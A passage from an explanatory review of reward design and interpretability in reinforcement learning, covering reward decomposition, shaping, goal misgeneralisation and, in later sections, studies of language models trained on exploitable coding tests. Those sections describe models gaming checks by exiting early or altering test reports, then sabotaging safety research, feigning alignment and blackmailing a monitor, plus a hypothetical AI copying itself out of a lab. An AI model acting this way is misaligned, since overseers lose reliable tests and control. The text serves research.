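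The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network's reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network's reward depended on the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score when testing programs that learn rewards.

However, their maps highlighted some differences that hardly affected behaviour. In a grid with two goal blocks, the learned reward gave very different numbers from the true one, yet agents trained on either did almost equally well. The learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. In Seaquest, hiding the score made the learned reward much noisier, but agents trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. Saliency maps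 treat all changes in output alike, even though doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged and a small change that reverses the order of two options may alter it greatly.

### Tests with human readers

None of these four studies tested whether people understood the rewards better. Devidze and colleagues assumed that sparse or structured rewards are easier to interpret, and Jenner and Gleave judged their results from the plots. The corridor examples show that the assumption can fail, but they don't show how often it fails for real readers.

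Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, give three reasons why showing people a whole reward function may not help. It may contain too many features to consider at once, the features may mean nothing to a person, or the person may understand them all and still be unable to turn them into a plan. They proposed four tests of understanding:

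- describing in one's own words how the agent decides
- picking the features that matter from a list and weighting them
- choosing the best of several runs
- demonstrating the best run oneself

The last test scores a demonstration by its return as a fraction of the best possible return. In the corridor, a person who starts in cell 3 and makes one wrong move before leaving scores 8.1/10 = 0.81. Someone who had seen only the V∗ version of the reward would get full marks on this test, but would probably fail to pick "reaching the exit" from a list of features. Someone who had seen only the base reward would pick that feature easily, but might demonstrate a poor route in a large maze. If a study used only one of these tests, the reward it favoured could depend on which test it used.

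An experiment with people supports the first half of this example. For *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016), Lieder and Griffiths recruited 250 people to play a game in which they flew a plane between six cities, choosing between two flights in each city. After every flight, the round had a 1 in 6 chance of ending. The only profitable route was a loop of four flights worth 140, −30, −70 and −30 points, and many players avoided it because of the 70-point loss.

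Some players saw rewards shaped with V∗. Every correct flight then showed 2 points, including the one that lost the player 70 under the original rewards, and every wrong flight showed between 0 and −76. The correct flights showed 2 instead of 0 because Lieder and Griffiths had shifted all the numbers to keep the average the same. They scored all players by the original points.

| Rewards shown | Median score per round | Median time per choice |
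|---|---|---|
| Original | −18.75 | 1.72 s |
| Shaped with V∗ | +5.00 | 1.14 s |
| Shaped with a rough estimate of V∗ | −5.00 | 1.65 s |
| Bonus for approaching the best city | −21.25 | 1.12 s |

The V∗ version has more distinct numbers than the original, but players found it easier to act on. The test measured only their choices. Nobody asked the players what the rewards meant, and they didn't know that the numbers had been changed.

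The last row shows that a reward can be easy to use and still mislead people. Players in this group got 50 extra points for each flight that brought them closer to the most valuable city, with no penalty for flying away. They chose as quickly as the V∗ group, but many followed a loop of three flights that earned nothing overall. In one city, practice made them less likely to choose the correct flight. A designer who judged readability by response speed would have rated this reward as highly as the V∗ version.

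Later studies tested reward explanations more directly. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that people judged an agent's preferences more accurately when they saw its expected returns broken down by type of reward.

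In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) linked the complexity of an explanation to the effort needed to process it, and its informativeness to how well people understand it. Informativeness here means how much information an explanation gives a person, whereas in EXPRD it means how quickly an agent can learn from a reward. If the same holds for reward functions, removing entries should make a reward easier to read, but readers will understand it better only if the remaining entries contain the information they need.

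## Can the parts of a reward explain an agent's actions?

Someone who understands every term in a reward function may still not know why an agent chose one move over another. The agent compares action values, each of which is the sum of all the rewards the agent expects after that action. In reward decomposition, the designer divides the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate action value for each part.

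Earlier researchers had used this idea mainly to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used it to explain decisions. If the reward is a sum of parts, so is the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q_c(s, a) counts only rewards of type c, for an agent that takes action a and then follows its policy. To explain why the agent prefers a₁ to a₂, we subtract one set of values from the other, part by part:

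Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it. In the corridor with a bonus of 3 for every move right, the agent's reward has two parts, the exit and the bonus. In cell 3, the agent turns back instead of leaving.

| Part | Moving left, then shuttling | Leaving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Bonus | 14.21 | 3 | +11.21 |
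| Total | 14.21 | 13 | +1.21 |

The total shows only that moving left is better by 1.21. From the parts, the designer can see that the agent gives up the exit for the bonus, and therefore which term to fix. The separate values also reveal the fault earlier than the agent's behaviour. In cell 0 the agent moves right, as it should, but its exit value is 0 for both moves because its policy never leads to the exit.

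This works only if the designer has divided the reward usefully. If one part called "progress" combined the exit reward and the bonus, the explanation would be only that moving left brings 1.21 more progress.

### Values that describe the same policy

The parts explain a decision only if their values all assume the same future behavior. One earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, instead updates each part as if the agent would go on to do whatever is best for that part alone. In cell 3, it would give moving left an exit value of 8.1, which assumes the agent turns around and leaves, and a bonus value of 14.21, which assumes it never leaves. An agent that acted on the sum would shuttle for any bonus above about 0.51, although leaving is optimal for bonuses up to about 2.68.

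Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this fault in a small grid world with gold and treasure. An agent trained with the hybrid method stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would end the episode, and the agent's values predicted that it would also collect some gold if it waited.

Another method, decomposed SARSA, updates the value of every part using the agent's actual next action. These values are consistent, but they describe the policy the agent follows during training, including random exploratory moves. The agent usually stops making those moves once training ends, so the explanation describes an agent that acts more randomly than the one in use.

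Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used a third rule. It finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and moves every part towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

They proved that the estimate for each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy when the estimates are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The proof does not cover neural networks, although in the grid world the networks' values came close to the exact ones.

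### The fewest reasons that justify a choice

A reward with a dozen parts gives a dozen differences, which may be too many to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to what they call a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a short cut to the main road, with these differences:

| Part | Difference |
|---|---|
| Time | +6 |
| Battery | +4 |
| Tolls | +1 |
| Collision risk | −5 |
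| Wear | −2 |
| Noise | −1 |

The reasons against the short cut add up to 8. The method finds the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs them. Time alone is not enough, but time and battery together come to 10.

The method then shows why the explanation needs both the time and battery savings. Without the smaller saving, the advantage would be 6, so the method looks for the smallest set of negative reasons that total more than 6. Collision risk and wear total 7, so the explanation can omit tolls and noise. The short explanation is that the robot saves time and battery, and needs both savings to make up for the collision risk and wear.

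This still explains the robot's preferences as its designer divided them. If the designer split time into "time driving" and "time waiting", worth 3 each, the shortest list of positive reasons would grow from two to three, though the robot would behave the same way.

### What happens to a shaping reward

Suppose the designer makes a potential-based shaping reward one of the named parts. Because its discounted rewards telescope, this part has the same value for every action:

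Q_F(s, a) = −Φ(s)

The shaping part is −Φ(s) for every action in state s, so it cancels when two actions are compared and does not help explain why the agent chose one over the other. In the corridor, where the potential is three times the cell number, the shaping part in cell 3 is −9 for both moves.

This holds once the estimates have converged, but early in training the shaping part can still favour one action. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent updates each move in cell 3 once. The shaping part is then −0.9 for leaving and −0.36 for moving left, and the explanation correctly shows that shaping favours moving left by 0.54. The agent still leaves, because the exit part favours leaving by 1.

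That difference should shrink to zero as training continues, which gives designers a test. If the value of the shaping part still differs between actions late in training, the estimates have not converged or the shaping reward does not meet the theorem's conditions. The test uses differences between actions rather than the values themselves because −Φ(s) can be large without affecting the choice.

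A bonus that doesn't come from a potential need not cancel. In the corridor, it contributes 11.21 to the comparison even after perfect training.

### Shaping rewards in a moon landing

Juozapaitis and colleagues applied their method to Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The reward includes 100 points for landing safely, penalties for crashing (100 points) and using fuel, and shaping. They split the shaping into separate parts for tilt, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed.

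They were surprised to find that the shaping parts almost entirely determined the agents' choices. Near the pad, where they expected the risk of crashing to matter most, the shortest explanation for firing the main engine included only speed and distance. They concluded that the environment's own reward had hardly any influence.

If the shaping had been exactly potential-based, these parts should have cancelled. They might not have if training used the game's usual code, which appears to omit the discount factor. The version in the software library plangym, adapted from the standard one, computes shaping as Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Juozapaitis and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so each step would add 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the potential-based reward, as in the humanoid experiment. A lander hovering at a potential of −100 would lose a point per step, over three times the penalty for firing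 its main engine.

The code also replaces the whole reward for the last move with +100 or −100. The agent's total reward therefore still includes the potential of the state just before the end, which is lower if the agent arrives fast or tilted. Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator slightly, so their version may have differed, and their neural networks may not have converged.

Even so, a small crash part does not mean that the agent ignores crashing. Each comparison changes one action and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A skilled lander can make up for one badly timed engine burst, so its risk of crashing may be almost the same either way. These agents did land safely and consistently. Finding out what the shaping changed would require training agents without it and comparing their behaviour.

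Designers can now check this more easily because MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a public version of the game, returns the landing or crash result, the shaping and the two fuel penalties as four separate rewards.

### Testing the explanations on people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people who know little about AI. The study recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. Its reward had six parts, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities).

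One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps for the agent's values. A third saw the game with bars showing the value of each action for each part of the reward, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing that choice and any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars.

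Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's actions, however, varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved as it saw more explanations. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. One participant without explanations predicted one of these three correctly by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

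The bars helped people describe the agent, but the study found no general improvement in predicting its actions. The short session and small number of decisions may partly explain this. Participants also had to apply explanations of past decisions to new situations, where the values could be quite different.

The bars also reflected mistakes that the agent no longer made after training. Anderson and colleagues trained it with decomposed SARSA, so its values included losses from random attacks on its own side. The trained agent attacked friendly objects only when it had no alternative, yet the bars often showed large expected losses from such attacks. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this "paranoia". These participants had read the values correctly, but someone who used the values to predict the trained agent's actions would have expected it to keep making those mistakes.

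Later researchers have often combined decomposition with other explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several such combinations, including one with summaries of the agent's policy.

### Rewards written as stages

Reward decomposition divides a reward by type, but many tasks also have stages. A coffee-delivery robot should get a reward for entering the office only if it has already picked up the coffee. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents such rewards as a small automaton, which is a set of named stages with rules for moving between them.

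Their reward machine for the coffee task starts in stage u₀. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to u₁. When the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot breaks a decoration in either stage, the machine stops without giving a reward. A separate labelling function detects these events and passes them to the machine.

The same move into the office can thus earn a reward of 0 or 1, depending on what the robot did before. To choose well, the agent needs the current stage as an input, as well as its position. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but they have a finite number of stages, so they cannot count visits to a place without limit.

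Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive a potential from the stages. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can trigger any event in one step, and calculate the value v∗ of each stage. In the coffee task, with a discount factor of 0.9, u₁ is worth 1, u₀ is worth 0.9 and the end is worth 0. They then use −v∗ as the potential. The minus sign is meant to encourage the agent to move towards completion, but *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a positive sign also worked in practice and gave shaping rewards that were easier to interpret.

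| Event | Shaped reward with Φ = −v∗ | Shaped reward with Φ = v∗ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no coffee yet | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Robot picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, robot has coffee | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Robot delivers coffee | 2 | 0 |
| Robot breaks a decoration, no coffee yet | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Robot breaks a decoration, robot has coffee | 1 | −1 |

With the positive sign, progress earns 0 and everything else earns a negative reward. With the negative sign, breaking a decoration earns almost a full point, and waiting earns more than picking up coffee. Both versions have the same optimal policies, but under the negative sign the decorations could attract an inexperienced agent, as lava attracted the agents in the earlier grid.

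A reward machine is easy to read because it specifies what the task requires and in what order, but it doesn't describe the policy the agent learns. In one learning method that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested, the agent learns a separate policy for each move between stages. When the task is to bring coffee to an office, the agent therefore goes to the nearest coffee station, even if another would make the whole trip shorter. Their other methods can learn the shorter trip from the same machine. Someone who had read only the machine could predict that a competent agent would get coffee before going to the office, but not which coffee station it would choose.

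### One set of concepts for training and explaining

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides reward-based explanations into decomposition and shaping. Shaping here means designing a reward that people can understand from the start. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) use one model both to shape an agent's reward and to explain its actions to people.

The model works with concepts, such as "blocks an opponent win" in the board game Connect 4. Das and colleagues require a concept to come from human knowledge of the task, relate to the goal and apply to many situations. They trained a neural network to match game moves with sentences about these concepts. For Connect 4, they used about 3 million correct and incorrect pairs of moves and sentences. The network retrieves the closest sentence for each new move.

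During training, the agent gets a fixed reward for the concept in that sentence: 1 for taking the centre or making three in a row, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. After training, people see the sentence itself, for example an explanation that the agent played column 4 because this "provides center dominance". The agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate to one rewarded only for the game's result. The network retrieved the wrong sentence 13.9% of the time.

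These rewards are direct bonuses, so the theorem does not guarantee that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. The agent earns as much for two blocks as for a win. The experiments gave no sign that this harmed the agent's win rate, but they covered only one set of bonuses, which Das and colleagues had chosen by trying different values.

In Lunar Lander, both the concepts and the rewards came from the game's existing shaping function. The agent learned roughly as fast as with the original function, so the network reproduced a known reward but did not improve on it.

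Das and colleagues tested the explanations by having beginners play three scored games, watch an expert agent with one kind of explanation, and then play three more. Each group had 15 people.

| Explanation | Mean adjusted score, Connect 4 | Mean adjusted score, Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action only | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and its value | −0.104 | −0.067 |
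| Concepts from the network | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped over time | not tested | 0.156 |

In Connect 4, the concept explanations improved people's scores significantly. In Lunar Lander, they helped only after Das and colleagues removed less urgent concepts and combined repeated ones, such as several small corrections of tilt. People in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, even in groups whose scores had not improved, so asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing it.

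The scores were based on the same rewards that the agents had trained on, so a Connect 4 player earned points for blocks and for three in a row as well as for wins. Only the concept explanations named exactly these things. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what earned points. The study also measured how well people played and did not ask them to predict the agent's actions.

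The explanations describe moves more than they describe the policy. The network receives the board before and after a move, but not the agent's values or plans. It could give the same explanation about the centre if a player choosing at random happened to play column 4. The explanation may well be relevant to the trained agent, because the agent earned rewards for that concept, but it does not show that the concept decided this particular move. The differences between parts of the value would show that.

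### Reading the potential itself

In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) instead tried to make the potential readable. They tested this on Taxi, a small grid in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Training alternates between teaching a neural network action values and fitting a simpler formula to the network's state values. The formula then serves as the potential for the next round.

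In the linear version, the potential is a weighted sum of 19 features of the state:

Φ(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₉x₁₉

The features describe the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The quadratic version also has a weight for each pair of features. In the linear version, "passenger in the taxi" had the largest average weight over ten runs, and Kim and colleagues interpret this feature as a subgoal the agent had discovered.

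The weights show which states the formula values, but they explain little about individual moves. In the linear version, a column has the same weight whatever the destination, so the weight can't explain why the taxi turns left on one trip and right on another. The quadratic version can link a column to a destination, but it can't represent the destination mattering more once the passenger is aboard, because that involves three features at once. The network that chooses the actions doesn't have these limits, so it can follow rules that the readable formula leaves out.

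The formula explains the policy even less if the potential meets the theorem's conditions, because the potential then cancels from every comparison between actions once the values have converged. The weights may still accurately summarize what the network assigns high value to, but the potential they define no longer explains any of the agent's choices.

The evidence that the method improves training is also weak. The linear version learned the task in all ten runs, the quadratic version in nine and the plain network in eight. If the linear version and the plain network were equally reliable, there would still be about a 24% chance that both failures in their twenty runs came from the plain network. The quadratic version reached an average reward of 5 after about 660 training epochs, faster than the plain network at 718, but the linear version was slower than both at 736.

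Kim and colleagues suggest that their method could help where rewards are sparse or delayed. But when they tried a sparser version of Taxi, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for illegal actions, it "didn't work well at all". They tested only Taxi, and did not ask people to interpret the weights or use them to predict what the taxi would do.

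## Does the reward tell us what a trained agent will do in new situations?

Action values, concept sentences and readable potentials all describe an agent in the environment where it trained. The reward doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do elsewhere. If the corridor's exit moves, the agent with one estimate per cell still goes right, even though it was rewarded for leaving the corridor. A neural network that sees the whole corridor could learn either to follow the exit or to go right, because both policies earn the same reward in training.

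### Reward as a signal that changes the policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reward need not be what the trained agent pursues. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities directly. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, changes the network's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = αG∇log π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, G is the return that followed the action, and ∇log π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A positive return makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in this state and in states the network treats as similar. The return only scales the update. It is not normally an input to the network, and the trained agent can act without anyone computing it.

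In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that result, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The robot may later work out that the button causes this strengthening, but its training has not given it a reason to press the button itself. Turner expects that a robot that aims to put trash away would avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

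Some algorithms are proven to reach the optimal policy whatever the reward, but Turner argues that these proofs require far more exploration than a real agent can do. If taking a drug on the other side of the world earned a huge reward, an algorithm that updated every state would eventually send the agent there. An agent that never tries the drug gets no such update, and it can't try every action in the real world because it would soon destroy itself.

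Turner also objects to reading a reward function as a ranking of outcomes, and names reward shaping as the most prominent case where that reading fails. A designer who rewards a robot for approaching a ball doesn't value the approach for its own sake.

### Could training still produce an agent that seeks reward?

Turner argues that selecting policies with high returns does not specifically favour those that aim for high returns, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

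This answer shows that the objection is not enough to prove its conclusion, but reward-seeking remains one of the policies that fit the training data. Turner accepts that capable agents will probably value reward to some extent, as many people seem to, but expects this to be weaker than their other aims. Training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen it, because a policy that aims at reward could help with tasks that have little else in common, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Turner had not analysed agents that start as language models, which may have learned a good deal about rewards and tests from text before anyone trains them with rewards.

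The two sides predict the same behavior in training but different behavior when a new situation separates the reward from the task. Suppose the robot can either put the trash away with the button disconnected or press the button and leave the trash on the floor. A reward-seeking robot would press the button, but Turner expects the robot to put the trash away.

Yudelson and Ivanov came closer to testing this with language models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on coding tasks with many different flaws that let a model pass without doing the work. They didn't tell the models about the flaws. On new tasks, both models sought reward more often than before training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

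However, the increase was largest on tasks that resembled the training or where the scoring was obvious. In one maze task, the models rarely searched for the file containing the reward function, although they exploited it when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, which is closer to what Turner expected than to a general pursuit of reward. They caution that longer or more varied training might have produced a stronger drive.

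### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also pursue something that is neither the reward nor the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied, so agents could not succeed by memorising a series of moves.

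Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training reward specified. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, these agents scored badly on the reward they had trained on. That reward was sparse and easy to read, and it specified the task correctly.

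With the reward unchanged, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. Those agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

The agents' value estimates would not have reliably predicted their behavior either. Each agent was trained with a policy that chose actions and a critic that estimated state values. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable and found that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, but the policy ran through it all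 114 times that an agent got there.

In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They had come to pursue keys as an end rather than a means, even though the reward included no bonus for keys.

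Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare the probability of an agent's path if it is pursuing some reward with the probability of that path if it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a reward. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started somewhere new. They note that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

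### Predicting from the training history

More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tried to predict such preferences. It trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object, and the other 96 then trained on a second. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

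The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Each object was given a single score, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. But the latest reward alone did not determine the scores, because agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second. If both goals had the same shape, for example, agents learned to value the new colour much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could change an agent's preferences considerably.

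Brown and Young therefore predicted an agent's preferences from its whole training history. Their method represents the agent by a few numbers for how strongly it responds to different features. It simulates how each stage of training would change these numbers and uses them to calculate the agent's choices. The predictions were accurate even for kinds of training sequence the method had not been fitted to.

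Researchers still need experiments to learn which features matter. Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze task, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Shaping as a misleading cue

A shaping reward could make goal misgeneralisation more likely, though this is an inference that neither group tested. Suppose a designer gives the CoinRun agent a potential that rises from left to right. The optimal policies stay the same wherever the coin is, but the agent now gets feedback for moving right throughout each level, and for the coin only once. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the true goal that are simpler or give more frequent feedback, and the potential would make feedback for "go right" more frequent.

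While every coin is at the right end of the level, a potential based on distance to the coin would give almost the same rewards as one based on progress to the right. If some training levels have coins elsewhere, an agent that runs past a coin loses reward under the coin-based potential but gains reward under the left-to-right one. In those levels, shaping could help the agent learn what to pursue, or slow it down if the potential is poorly chosen.

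Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first stage of training through 3 million steps of the second, so habits learned from a shaping reward might also persist after the reward is removed.

### When the same action leads somewhere else

In the cases so far, the agent stopped learning before its situation changed. A designer may instead reuse the reward to train an agent in the new environment. Whether potential-based shaping remains harmless then depends on how the program stores the shaping term.

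Suppose a room has two doors. Each door leads to either a good room, where leaving earns 10, or a poor room, where leaving earns 5. The left door leads to the good room 80% of the time and the poor room 20% of the time, and these odds are reversed for the right door. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left door is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.1 and the right door is worth 5.4. The designer uses the optimal state values as the potential, so the potential is 8.1 in the first room, 10 in the good room and 5 in the poor room.

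One program calculates the shaping reward from the room the agent actually enters, which gives 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = 0.9 for the good room and 0.9 × 5 − 8.1 = −3.6 for the poor one. Another program averages these rewards over the transition probabilities and stores one number for each door as R′(s, a), 0 for the left and −2.7 for the right. In both programs, leaving either room earns nothing, because the potential cancels the reward. The two programs give the same action values at first, but different ones if somebody swaps the rooms behind the doors.

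| Action value | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward, before the swap | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Base reward, after the swap | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Shaped by the actual next room, after the swap | −2.7 | 0 |
| Shaped by the stored averages, after the swap | 0 | −2.7 |

The reward based on the actual next room still favours the correct door by 2.7, because the shaping rewards cancel along any path the agent takes. The stored averages favour the wrong door, because they were computed with the old transition probabilities. An agent trained on these averages will learn to go left.

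Skalse and colleagues list averaging among the changes that preserve all action values, but it preserves them only under the transition probabilities used in the average. Here the stored numbers are also the advantages of the two moves, so a reward learned as an advantage carries the same risk.

Fu, Luo and Levine made a related argument in 2018 about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from demonstrations. A reward inferred in one environment may depend on that environment's transitions, and it can then fail in another. Their adversarial method therefore learns a reward that depends only on the state, plus a separate potential-based term that a designer can discard before training an agent in a new environment.

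### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Coding tasks for language models usually give a reward when a program passes automated tests, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else such a model learns. They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training that allowed three cheats. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to any value, or alter the test report. The models learned about these cheats either from their prompts or from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, in an earlier stage of training.

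Models that learned to cheat on tests also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on a narrow fault leads to much broader ones. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests.

Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat and gets the same reward, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappears. The reward therefore cannot by itself determine how a model will behave in other situations.

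*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. It scored misbehaviour on ten measures, including whether the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. In five runs, models that learned to cheat had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

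They also tried to inoculate a model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then gave answers that supported this view, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, worse than the models that had not seen the documents. A forecast based on its answers about cheating would have been wrong.

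Other replications found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied between models and tests. One version of the smallest model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all tests was 12.8%. In the main runs that used only prompts or only synthetic documents, the larger models that learned to cheat averaged at most 6.4%, although a run with differently worded hints reached 8.6%. In a test on the smallest model, inoculation prompts had no clear benefit.

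Yudelson and Ivanov's two models showed almost no wider misbehaviour on the six tests that Anthropic used. Both models did develop it after supervised training on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. Their own models had to discover each cheat and may have learned them as separate tricks.

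The training data a model sees before reinforcement learning can also affect whether it cheats. *Countdown-Code*, a study of open models on a mathematical coding task, found that including as little as 1% of cheating examples in this earlier data was enough for cheating to reappear during reinforcement learning, which then spread it to other kinds of task.

Standard tests can miss the wider misbehaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80% ordinary conversations and 20% insecure code. The model gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but when a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3% were harmful. In another experiment, they used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. When the same prompt was present, the trained model gave harmful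 answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions. These results are a reason to include prompts that resemble the training data when testing a model. Because the experiments used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, they do not show how often inoculation fails in Anthropic's setting.

### Too little training on a reward, or too much

Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, describes a conflict between two ways of making an agent safer. Training "sculpts" an agent's motivations to fit the reward more closely. With too much sculpting, the agent learns to exploit every error in the reward. For example, if human approval earns reward, a very capable agent might threaten people to get it. With too little sculpting, the agent keeps motivations from early in training, which depend on the order of its experiences and may not match the reward in a new situation.

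The grid agents that collected bonuses in a loop fit the first description, because stopping their training earlier would have produced better agents. The CoinRun agents instead needed training levels in which running right failed. More training on the same levels would probably not have helped, since running right already earned the full reward.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as a human brain does. It would judge plans by learned values, and the reward would correct those values only after the AI had carried out a plan. If the plan was to copy itself out of a laboratory, the correction would come too late. Byrnes thinks that stopping all training at a single point is too crude and suggests blocking only certain updates, but doesn't claim to have a solution.

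People do something similar when they avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They act on their current values and refuse a reward that would change those values. This is good for the person, but a designer would find it much harder to predict an agent that protected its existing aims from the reward in this way.

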